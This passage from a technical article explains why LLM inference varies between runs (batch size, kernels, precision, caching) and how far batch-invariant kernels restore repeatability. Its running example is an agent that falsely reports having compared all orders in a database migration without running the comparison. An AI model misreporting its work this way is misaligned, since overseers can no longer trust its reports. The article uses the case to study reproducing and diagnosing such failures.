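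A tester who runs her own server can send the same batch twice to check whether the output changes even when the batch doesn't. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, included this control in all their measurements. They ran each text alone twice and found no changed tokens in any valid run.

### From server load to a flipped token

A server usually processes several requests together, because a GPU can do this in little more time than it needs for one. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a server's total output rose from 845 tokens per second with ten requests to 931 with eleven. At each pass, the server stacks the current token of every active request into a matrix with one row per token, so the number of rows changes whenever another user's request arrives or finishes.

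Kernels divide their work according to the shape of that matrix. They add in the same order every time for a given shape, but may use another order if the number of rows changes.

Suppose the request at step 180 shared the server with 40 others in the live run but shares it with only three in the branch. With the smaller batch, a kernel computes a long sum in four parts instead of all at once, which changes the total slightly. The change carries through dozens of layers to the final token scores (logits). In the live run, a token that begins the false claim scored 12.5 and one that begins a tool call scored 12.4375. In the branch, the two scores are swapped, so the agent calls the tool and runs the comparison.

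The server is deterministic in that it gives identical replies when an identical set of requests arrives in the same way. But the tester controls only her own request. The server lacks batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical result can depend on which other requests the server processes with it, and how many. Thinking Machines adds that servers running on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

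For most kernels, other users' requests affect a token's result only by changing the size of the batch, not through the text they contain. Gond and colleagues found that standard matrix multiplication gives a token the same result wherever its row is in the matrix, as long as the total number of rows stays fixed.

Different batch sizes can also happen to share a reduction order. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared texts processed alone with the same texts in batches, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. For texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the positions, but a batch of 32 changed it at none. For texts of 512 tokens, none of these batch sizes had any effect. A tester who tries one prompt a few times could therefore wrongly conclude that her server is repeatable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found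 no differences on Apple's graphics chips for operations that varied on NVIDIA's, so batch dependence comes from how engineers write the kernels, and rounding doesn't make it inevitable.

### Where the order changes inside the model

Three operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers: matrix multiplication, attention and normalization.

In matrix multiplication, each output is a sum of K products, where K is often in the thousands. The kernel divides the outputs into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one core, which calculates every sum in the tile from start to finish. A small batch produces too few tiles to keep all the cores busy. In Modular's example, a batch of up to 64 rows produces 128 tiles for a chip with 304 compute units, so more than half of the units are idle.

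When a small batch would leave some of a GPU's processing units idle, a kernel can split each sum across several units, a method known as split-K. For a sum of 8,192 products, four units might each add 2,048 before another step adds the four partial sums. The result can differ slightly from a single sum of all 8,192 because the order of addition affects rounding. Kernels may also use a different hardware instruction for small batches, which can change the order too.

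Attention lets the model use earlier text by calculating a weighted sum over all the previous tokens for each new one. During generation, a request has only one new token at a time, so the kernel often divides the previous tokens among several cores. Thinking Machines give the example of 1,000 previous tokens in four parts of 250. When the batch is larger, the other requests already keep the cores busy, so the kernel may use fewer, longer parts. By step 180, the migration's context could be tens of thousands of tokens long, so there are many ways to divide it.

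Normalization keeps the numbers inside the model at a similar scale. A common version, RMSNorm, takes the d numbers that represent a token and calculates

yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

where the weights wᵢ come from training. The sum of squares is the part that depends on the order. In a large batch, each core can handle whole tokens. In a small one, the kernel may divide a single token's sum between cores.

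### When a small change flips the token

Let z₁ and z₂ be the two highest logits in the live run, with a gap of d = z₁ − z₂. In the branch, they change by small amounts e₁ and e₂. The second token wins if z₂ + e₂ is greater than z₁ + e₁, which means

d < e₂ − e₁

Rounding changes which of the top two tokens has the higher logit only if it raises the second token's logit relative to the first's by more than the gap d between them. Raising both logits equally has no effect on the choice. If neither logit moves by more than ε, the order can't change when d is greater than 2ε. The same condition applies to the third token and those below it, but their gaps from the first are wider.

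Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured this on 32,640 next-token choices, running each text first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19 percent. In all 62, the gap between the top two tokens was below 0.05, although only 4.3 percent of the choices had gaps that small. If two tokens share all the probability, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to 51.2 percent against 48.8. Fewer than one in twenty of these near-ties changed.

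This lets the tester judge whether rounding could have changed a particular word. Many servers can return the logarithms of the token probabilities, and at temperature one the difference between two of these equals the difference between the logits. If the first word of the false report led by 5, rounding almost certainly didn't decide it, although an earlier flip could still have led to that word. *MarginGate* (2026) treats a narrow gap as a warning sign and recomputes only the tokens that have one. No single threshold suits every model. *MarginGate* needed a larger one for a DeepSeek reasoning model, which flipped at wider gaps than the other models.

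Even a low rate of differences per token can affect many replies. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also had a fine-tuned version of the small Qwen model answer 256 school maths questions in bfloat16. The answers averaged about 119 tokens, and 53.8 percent of them differed in at least one place when the model ran the questions in a batch of 32 instead of alone.

### One prompt, 1,000 completions

Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times.

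All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, after giving Feynman's date of birth, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the variation must therefore have come from later differences among those 992. The batch size can change at every pass as requests start and finish, so each completion may have its own sequence of reduction orders.

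With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were the same. This is good evidence for the batch-size explanation, because the new kernels still rounded results and ran in parallel.

Once two outputs differ, they rarely match again. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, and again under normal load. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost no matching stretches after the first difference. This is expected, because the model generates each token based on all the text before it, including its own earlier output.

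### Other ways the arithmetic can change

Besides batch size, the way a server splits a prompt can affect the reduction order. Servers often process a long prompt in several chunks so that it doesn't hold up other requests. Thinking Machines describe an attention kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored and new tokens separately. If it receives 128 tokens at once, it uses four blocks. If it has already stored 80 and then receives 48, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, so it adds up five partial results instead of four. The prompt at step 180 is long enough that a server may well split it differently in the branch. A prefix cache, which reuses stored results for the start of a prompt, can create the same kind of boundary.

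The number of GPUs matters when a model is too large for one. Each GPU calculates part of a sum, and the GPUs then add their parts together, so changing from two GPUs to four changes the number of parts. Gond and colleagues found that with one common method, in which the GPUs pass partial sums around a ring, the order of addition also depends on a token's position in the batch.

A different GPU model or a new version of the software may use different tile sizes or instructions. Thinking Machines says its repeatable matrix multiplication gives identical results only on the same hardware and software. A provider with several kinds of GPU may send the live run's request to one and the branch's to another without telling the tester.

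Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which can magnify small differences. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that score highest for it. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to another expert with different weights, which may change the result far more than the rounding itself. Hydari and Iqbal list both routing and expert load among the causes of variation in token probabilities. Load matters because other users' texts determine how many tokens each expert receives, so the shape of an expert's calculation can change even when the overall batch size doesn't. The Qwen model in the 1,000-completion test is a mixture of experts, and it became fully repeatable with batch-invariant kernels, so its router apparently added no randomness of its own.

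Speculative decoding speeds up generation by using a small draft model to propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. With exact arithmetic and greedy decoding, this would give the same text as the large model alone. But checking several tokens at once involves different matrix shapes from generating one, so the large model may pick a different token when the top candidates are nearly tied.

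Gond and colleagues measured a similar disagreement without a draft model. Their system generates tokens in ordinary, changing batches, then has the same model recompute them in groups of a fixed size. The recomputed tokens failed to match 96 times over 4,096 chat requests, and 3,351 times over the same number of requests based on scientific papers. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the difference. The requests based on papers had much longer prompts, but some artificial tests with fairly long prompts produced almost no mismatches.

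### How much precision matters

The number format determines how large a rounding difference can be. The table shows what Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found when they repeated their comparison on one GPU in three formats, again with 32,640 token choices.

| Format | Bits after the first digit | Smallest non-zero change in the gap | Flipped tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| float32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |
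| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |

The changes grow in proportion to the spacing between the values a format can represent. Between 8 and 16, that spacing is 1/16 in bfloat16 and 1/128 in float16. About half the gaps in the two 16-bit formats didn't change, because the underlying difference was small enough to be rounded away.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025) tested the effect on complete answers. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 setups, combining two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The next table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

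| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is a difference of about three problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Yuan and colleagues let them write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, so their outputs had many more chances to diverge. The lengths of the reasoning models' answers also had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens in bfloat16.

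On MATH500, a larger set of maths problems, the first model's answers differed between setups for more than 90 percent of problems in bfloat16 and 2.2 percent in float32. Higher precision makes flips much rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no flips in float32, but they tested far fewer tokens and changed only the batch size.

Yuan and colleagues also show an example in which the most likely token changed. In one setup, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The gap between their logits fell from about 0.125 to almost nothing, a change of one or two bfloat16 steps, depending on how large the logits were. Rounding in bfloat16 can therefore be enough to erase a lead of nearly six percentage points.

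It is less clear whether small or large batches give more repeatable results. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found more with larger ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty varied the batch size from 2 to 64, and the typical change in the gap stayed within 3 percent. The three groups used different models, GPUs and measures, so their results may not conflict. But the tester has no good reason to expect a lightly loaded server with small batches to reproduce the live run.

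### Sampling with a fixed seed

Fixing the seed at a higher temperature doesn't solve the problem. The seed determines the random number, but the sampler compares that number with probabilities that may have changed. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the sampler picks the first if the random number is below 0.60. The live run draws 0.595 and picks the first token. If rounding lowers that token's probability to 0.59 in the branch, the sampler draws the same number but picks the second token. A shift of 0.01 in the probability changes the token for about one seed in a hundred.

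With the Gumbel-max method described earlier, the condition for a flip is almost the same as for greedy decoding. At temperature T, it is

d/T + (g₁ − g₂) < (e₂ − e₁)/T

where token 1 is now the token that wins after the sampler adds the noise g, and d can be negative. Near-ties therefore occur at different places than in greedy decoding. A token that leads comfortably on its logit alone can end up almost level with another after the noise is added.

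Fu and colleagues measured how much a model's probabilities vary between runs. They ran each of ten exam questions 50 times in bfloat16 alongside other questions, using four models on four kinds of chip, one of them made by Huawei. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was similar for every model and chip.

An agent's reply is most likely to change where the model gave two tokens similar probabilities, for example when one token would start a tool call and the other would start the report. This follows from the formula that turns logits into probabilities. With two candidate tokens at temperature one, a small change e in the gap between their logits changes the probability p of either token by about p(1 − p)e. If e is 0.0625, a probability of 50 percent moves by about 1.6 percentage points, but one of 99 percent moves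 by only about 0.06.

Batching can also change the random numbers. If a server draws numbers for all its requests from one stream, the numbers each request gets depend on the other requests. Gond and colleagues note that the standard sampling function in PyTorch, the software library that many servers use, isn't repeatable under batching. SGLang, another open-source server, added a replacement that calculates each request's noise from that request's own seed, which makes the noise repeatable, though the logits can still change.

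Yuan and colleagues argue that low precision also makes average scores less stable when a model samples its answers. They measured how much average accuracy varied across six setups at a temperature of 0.7. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, with four runs per setup, the standard deviation was 0.32 percentage points in bfloat16 and 0.10 in float32. On AIME'24, with 64 runs per setup, the standard deviation was higher in float32 (0.74 points) than in bfloat16 (0.37). Averages over a limited number of sampled runs vary by chance, so this is much weaker evidence than their results for greedy decoding.

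## How far small numerical differences change agent runs

A changed token affects an agent's run more than a chatbot's answer because the harness acts on the text. If rounding makes the agent run the comparison at step 180 instead of writing the false report, every later request contains a tool result that the live run never had. The two runs then keep diverging even if rounding never changes another token.

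Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, twice asked an agent running Qwen3-32B at temperature zero to change the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task. The agent hadn't called a tool in either run before the texts diverged, so the environment can't have caused the difference.

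### How the chance of divergence grows

If each token has a chance f of changing, a run of n tokens stays identical to the original with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−fn)

If f were 1 in 10,000, a value chosen only for illustration, a 20,000-token run would have about a 13.5 percent chance of staying identical. That is the length of the migration agent's whole 200-step run if it writes 100 tokens per step. A branch covering only the last 20 steps would have 2,000 tokens and about an 82 percent chance of staying identical.

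Measured rates can be much higher. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) compared ordinary generation, which produces one token per pass, with speculative decoding, which checks several tokens at once, on the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Checking several tokens at once changed the top-ranked token at about 7 in every 1,000 positions. The texts had diverged in 32 percent of cases by token 64 and in 60 percent by token 128.

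As in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, the texts diverged only at near-ties, so how often they diverged depended on the kind of text. Speculative decoding changed 41 percent of answers to school maths problems, but 81 and 74 percent of answers to two sets of science questions, where near-ties were about twice as common.

This makes the formula misleading if the tester uses a single average rate. Suppose half the runs contain no near-ties and never change, while the other half average four flips each. The overall average is two flips per run, as in the example above, but about 51 percent of runs stay identical instead of 13.5 percent. In the migration, steps that copy order numbers probably contain few near-ties. A progress report in free prose probably contains more, so the false report may be one of the harder parts of the run to repeat.

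### Recomputing the context after a restore

Branching adds a source of rounding differences unrelated to other users. For each token in the context, the server calculates keys and values, intermediate results that attention uses later. In the live run, the server calculated them for the agent's own words one token at a time, as it generated the text. It processed each tool result when the harness sent it, and kept all the keys and values in its cache.

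By the time the tester restores step 180, the server may have restarted or reused the memory that held the live run's keys and values. If so, it recomputes them from the text of the first 179 steps in one pass or a few large chunks, which changes the rounding. The branch then starts with the same text as the live run but slightly different keys and values.

In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) gave 200 difficult science questions to a 14-billion-parameter model that writes three lines of reasoning, merges them and then answers. At the start of the merge, Lorup had the model continue once from the live cache and once from a cache rebuilt in one pass from the same tokens. In bfloat16, the two continuations differed for 166 questions. The first token was always the same, and the texts typically split 88 tokens later. In float32, the two continuations were identical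 for every question.

To check whether the cache was responsible, Lorup swapped the two caches and left everything else unchanged. In all 24 divergent cases tested, each continuation followed the cache it had received. The same happened in all 43 divergent cases with a later version of the model. Rebuilding the cache one token at a time, as in live generation, reproduced the live cache exactly in all 12 tests.

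Repeated runs of each of Lorup's two methods also matched each other exactly. As with Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored copies, identical branches don't prove that they match the live run.

### Cached and recomputed agent runs

Agents depend heavily on the prefix cache, because each request repeats nearly all of the previous one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured how the cache affects whole runs. The test used 80 episodes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model operates simulated apps over several rounds of conversation. Episodes averaged about ten requests. Patodiya used greedy decoding with a fixed seed, and sent one request at a time so that concurrent requests could not affect the arithmetic.

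With prefix reuse turned off, every run repeated exactly in all ten configurations, which covered three models and two servers (vLLM and llama.cpp). All 277,280 tokens and their log-probabilities matched.

With prefix reuse turned on, many episodes differed from the recomputed versions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, averaged over ten random episode orders. Each row is a different level of quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. The last column shows the median change in the gap between the top two logits, and comes from a single episode order.

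| Weights | Episodes that differed | Change in the gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.14 |

Quantization hardly changed the number of near-ties, but it made the rounding differences several times larger. The cause seems to be the software that computes with quantized weights rather than the weights' lower precision. When Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and ran them on the 16-bit kernels, the share of differing episodes fell from 81.9 to 33.4 percent. This pattern may be specific to llama.cpp, since the vLLM tests used only 16-bit weights. In those tests, 62.5 percent of episodes differed for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

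These figures count an episode as different if even one token changed, so some of those episodes may have made the same tool calls with slightly different wording. Longer runs also have more chances to differ. On single maths questions at 16-bit, 3.5 percent of replies changed. At that rate, ten independent requests would produce at least one change about 30 percent of the time, so run length could account for most of the 37.4 percent, although maths and tool use may not have equally many near-ties.

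### The state that the request leaves out

Repeating the cached runs didn't always give the same result either. llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations and looks for the one most similar to each new request. When Patodiya repeated the run with 4-bit weights, 31 of the 80 episodes changed with this cache on, and only one changed with it off. That one was the first episode, which began with an empty cache in one run and with data from earlier requests in the other.

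This could mean that cached replies are partly random, or that they depend on what the cache holds. To find out, Patodiya put the cache into a known state and sent each of 100 maths questions four times, twice with full recomputation and twice from the cache. The server's counts of reused tokens confirmed which path each request took. Each path gave the same reply both times for every question, at all four quantization levels and in three server sessions. But the two paths gave different replies on 2 of the 100 questions at 16-bit, 43 at 8-bit, 43 at 4-bit and 60 at 3-bit.

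Together, the request and the state of the server's cache therefore determined the reply. Patodiya concludes that cached serving is hard to reproduce because the request doesn't include the cache state. The response gives at most the number of tokens the server reused, and neither server cleared its cache between runs by default. A tester who has saved the exact request from step 180 still lacks the cache state that helped determine the reply.

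*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tested tool use in Polish, also found that the same prompt could get different output at different points in a run, but that a complete rerun reproduced all 80 trajectories.

Patodiya tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one type of consumer GPU. Hosted services, where many users share a server, may behave differently.

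### Serving features and request order

The cache is one of several things that change the arithmetic on a busy server. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran 3,380 maths, general knowledge and programming questions through a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on vLLM, changing one serving feature at a time. Seven of the changes, including prefix caching, splitting long prompts and speculative decoding, would not affect greedy output if arithmetic were exact. For comparison, Rane also restarted the server with nothing changed and sent the same questions in a different order.

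Reordering the questions changed 29 percent of the texts and 1.72 percent of the right-or-wrong grades. The seven features changed between 28 and 31 percent of texts and between 1.47 and 1.78 percent of grades, so none had a detectably larger effect than reordering. Long maths derivations were the most sensitive. The seven features changed 4.5 to 6.5 percent of grades on the hardest maths set, compared with at most 0.41 percent on general knowledge questions.

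Rane repeated everything with batch-invariant kernels. Every text was now reproduced exactly after restarts, in new orders and with all seven features. This is strong evidence that the features had changed answers only by changing the order of additions. Storing the cache in an 8-bit format still changed 3.9 percent of grades, because it discards information regardless of the order of additions.

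Ronan (2026), in *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, compared more sources of variation, using 2,244 questions and a similar model on four kinds of NVIDIA GPU:

| What changed | Grades that changed |
|---|---:|
| Restart in the same order, three of the GPUs | 0–0.013% |
| Restart in the same order, consumer RTX 5080 | 2.7% |
| Order of the requests | 3.7–4.6% |
| vLLM compiled its GPU code again from scratch | up to 4.7% |
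| Different GPU | 3.8–5.0% |

In a further test, 4.7 to 6.1 percent of grades differed between separate servers that each handled 96 requests at once. A server that handled one request at a time reproduced every text. Batch-invariant mode gave identical output on three of the four GPUs, even across devices. On the fourth, the data-centre GB300, the output still depended on the stored compiled code and didn't match that of the other three.

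Restarting a server once and seeing no change is a weak test of repeatability. In Ronan's tests, a GPU that repeated its outputs almost perfectly after a restart could still give different answers when the requests arrived in a different order.

### Text, actions and scores

These studies mostly measure changes in text or in scores, but agent runs can also differ in what the agent did. In the migration, "I compared all orders" and "I compared every order" differ only in wording, whereas running the comparison or skipping it is a difference in action. If the new database is correct either way, a benchmark that checks only the database gives the same score to a run that ran the comparison and one that falsely reported running it.

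In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran medical agents five times on each of 50 tasks with identical inputs and compared the tests, drugs and referrals the agents ordered. At a temperature of 0.7, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model placed an order in at least one run on 43 of the tasks, and its orders varied between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs but not in others, and on 28, the code, value or dose it recorded differed between runs. The benchmark still marked all five runs as failures on 22 of the 43 tasks.

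Text can also change without affecting the actions. With a smaller Qwen model at the same temperature, the runs diverged in 49 of the 50 tasks, but the orders differed in only 10 of the 20 tasks in which the agent placed an order.

Greedy decoding repeated exactly on the same server, so the variation in this experiment came from sampling. The experiment therefore can't show how often rounding changes an agent's actions. It does show that counting changed texts or changed scores isn't a good substitute for comparing tool calls.

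### Run-to-run variation in agent benchmarks

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. They tested three models with two harnesses, repeating each setting ten times. The percentage of issues solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of the ten repeats. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reliably reduce this variation. With one harness, Qwen3-32B still solved from 19.8 to 25.2 percent of the issues. Some of the variation may come from tools and timing rather than rounding.

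Results on individual issues varied far more between runs than the total scores did. Devstral-2, accessed through its developer's hosted service, solved 35.4 percent of issues in an average run at temperature zero. Given five attempts at each issue, it solved about 60 percent at least once.

In other benchmarks from 2026, overall scores also varied less between runs than results on individual tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall scores from five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents speed up programs, overall scores varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while an agent's score on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average.

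Some agents are much more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. The model fully succeeded every time on 42 tasks and never on six, so only two had mixed results. But most of these tasks were easy for the model, which left little room for variation. A test set built around failures would probably contain more tasks whose outcome varies between runs.

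### What a stable average can hide

Let a be the share of answers that change from right to wrong and b the share that change from wrong to right. The share of changed grades is a + b, but average accuracy changes by only b − a. If both are 5 percent, one answer in ten changes grade and average accuracy stays the same. The table shows the corresponding results from three of the studies.

| Comparison | Texts changed | Grades changed | Change in accuracy |
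|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lorup: rebuilt cache instead of live cache | 83% | 10% | +1.0 points |
| Patodiya: cached instead of recomputed, 4-bit, 500 maths questions | 45% | 2.4% | +1.2 points |
| Rane: same questions in another order | 29% | 1.7% | +0.2 points |

None of these changes in accuracy is large enough to rule out chance. Patodiya notes that an earlier study of single maths questions found a consistent shift in one direction, so a tester can't assume the changes always cancel out.

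Averages are also stable for a simple statistical reason. For N independent tasks, where the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, the standard deviation of the average score is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

Even if an agent had an independent 50% chance of passing each of 500 tasks, the standard deviation of its overall score would be only 2.2 percentage points. A benchmark score can therefore look fairly steady across runs even when the results on individual tasks are not repeatable.

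For rare failures, this can lead a tester to the wrong conclusion about a fix. Suppose 10 of 1,000 greedy migrations contain a false report. She changes the harness and reruns those ten, and only three still contain it. The change may have worked, or it may have done nothing, and different rounding may have removed seven false reports while creating seven new ones among the 990 runs she didn't repeat. To tell these apart, she has to rerun the ten with the old harness too, or repeat a sample of the runs that originally went well.

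## Making inference repeatable on one's own hardware

A tester who runs the model on her own server can remove most of this numerical variation. In the earlier formula Y = f(x, h, U, B), B is the variation inside the server. Batch-invariant kernels stop other users' requests from contributing to B, and a seed fixes the model's share of U. She can then run many seeded branches at once and reproduce any branch that contains the false report by rerunning it alone, as long as the tools return the same results.

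She has to use these kernels from step 1 of the live run. They add numbers in a different order from ordinary kernels, so turning them on only for the branches could itself change the reply at step 180.

### How batch-invariant kernels work

In a batch-invariant normalization kernel, one core adds all the squares for a token, even if the batch is small and most cores are idle. In tests by Gond and colleagues, the version Thinking Machines published was up to 50 percent slower than the standard kernel.

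For matrix multiplication, the kernel keeps its tile size fixed and doesn't use split-K, so one core computes each sum from start to finish. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the resulting inefficiency with a row of four numbers. An ordinary kernel splits the row between two processing units when it is the only row in the batch, but gives each unit whole rows when the batch has four. A batch-invariant kernel must use one method for both batches, so it either always splits rows, which adds unnecessary work for large batches, or never splits them, which leaves half the hardware idle for small ones.

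Gond and colleagues measured the difference in speed on one of the matrices in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. NVIDIA's standard library reached 527 trillion operations per second, while the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion. Part of this gap was avoidable, because the batch-invariant kernel didn't use some features of newer GPUs.

Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because a long context usually must be split between cores. A batch-invariant kernel can fix the size of each part instead of choosing the number of parts to suit the load. With parts of 256 tokens, a context of 1,000 tokens is always split into three full parts and one of 232.

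With parts of a fixed size, the boundaries stay in place as the context grows. Fixing the number of parts would also make the split independent of the batch, but the boundaries would move. If the server computed several tokens in one pass, it might divide the context according to the last token, and the earlier tokens would get different boundaries than if it had computed them one at a time.

The kernel must also treat cached and new tokens alike. In the earlier example, 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones formed five blocks instead of four because the kernel handled the two groups separately. It can avoid this by adding the new keys and values to the cache before processing everything as one sequence. This matters for a restored branch, where the server may recompute in one pass what it originally generated token by token.

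The request scheduler also has to split prompts at the same boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, the post that introduced SGLang's deterministic mode in September 2025, gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens each, a limit of 8,192 tokens per pass and attention parts of 2,048 tokens. SGLang would normally fill the first pass with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt's next attention part off after 144 tokens. In deterministic mode, it includes only the first 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next pass.

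DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two attention kernels that add numbers in the same order. One computes each sequence on a single processing unit, which is efficient when the GPU is full. The other spreads a sequence over several units when there is too little work to fill the GPU. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own and dropped split-K in most cases. It reports that the attention overhead is negligible and that its matrix multiplication matches or beats ordinary split-K in most major scenarios. The slowdowns that others have measured may therefore come more from unfinished engineering than from batch invariance itself.

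### What the guarantee covers

Zhao and colleagues guarantee that their system gives a request with the same seed the same output, whatever other requests are running, wherever it sits in the batch and whenever it arrives. This holds only if the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same. Batch-invariant kernels generally come with the same conditions.

A deterministic mode that works for one model may fail for another. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 in September 2026 on a single H200 GPU. They compared all the next-token scores bit by bit after changing one of four things: the other requests in the batch, how the server divided the prompt, whether it generated the text token by token or recomputed it, and whether it reused a cached prefix. The table shows how many comparisons matched in the deterministic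 modes. FA3 (FlashAttention-3) and Triton are attention backends, the software that computes attention.

| Model, server and backend | Batch | Prompt chunks | Generated or recomputed | Cached prefix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM, FA3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang, FA3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
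| Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, vLLM, FA3 | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, vLLM, Triton | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SGLang, FA3 | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SGLang, Triton | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |

A mismatch here means that at least one score changed slightly, which usually doesn't change the chosen token. However, SGLang's Triton backend uses different calculations for processing a prompt and for generating text, so a restored branch could start from different numbers even if results matched perfectly in tests that varied the load.

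Gemma 3 caused more trouble partly because some of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. FA3 uses the length of the longest context in the batch to determine whether it needs to apply that window, so another user's long request can change how it divides the work.

Qin and colleagues also built their own server, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to verify that these variations can't change its output, given some assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. Its output matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models, but Vosti runs on only one GPU.

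Some servers convert intermediate results to 8-bit numbers using one scaling factor for the whole batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this lets other requests affect the result even if every kernel is batch-invariant. To prevent this, the server needs a fixed factor or a separate one for each token.

A library can also break repeatability when the batch doesn't change. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of caching on NVIDIA's GH200, repeating the same computation gave identical results at only 30 percent of positions. PyTorch's deterministic setting didn't help. The cause was an attention routine in version 9.24 of cuDNN, an NVIDIA library. Turning off that routine made every position match without slowing generation. This is an exception to Thinking Machines' finding that forward passes normally repeat exactly.

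### Support in vLLM and SGLang

As of November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta. Setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1 turns it on. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, three families of AMD Instinct GPUs, and Intel GPUs with the Triton backend. vLLM lists about 40 tested models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. The list has Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, which fits Qin and colleagues' results. Prefix caching works in this mode, and Qin and colleagues found no mismatches when they used it with Llama.

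SGLang's deterministic mode, enabled with `--enable-deterministic-inference`, has expanded since its launch. In September 2025, it supported three attention backends (FlashInfer, FA3 and Triton), and Triton also let it run on AMD hardware. Prefix caching worked only with FA3, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, and results were repeatable only on one or two GPUs. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues had run a mixture-of-experts model in this mode on four GPUs, with FA3 and prefix caching, and found no differences in their tests.

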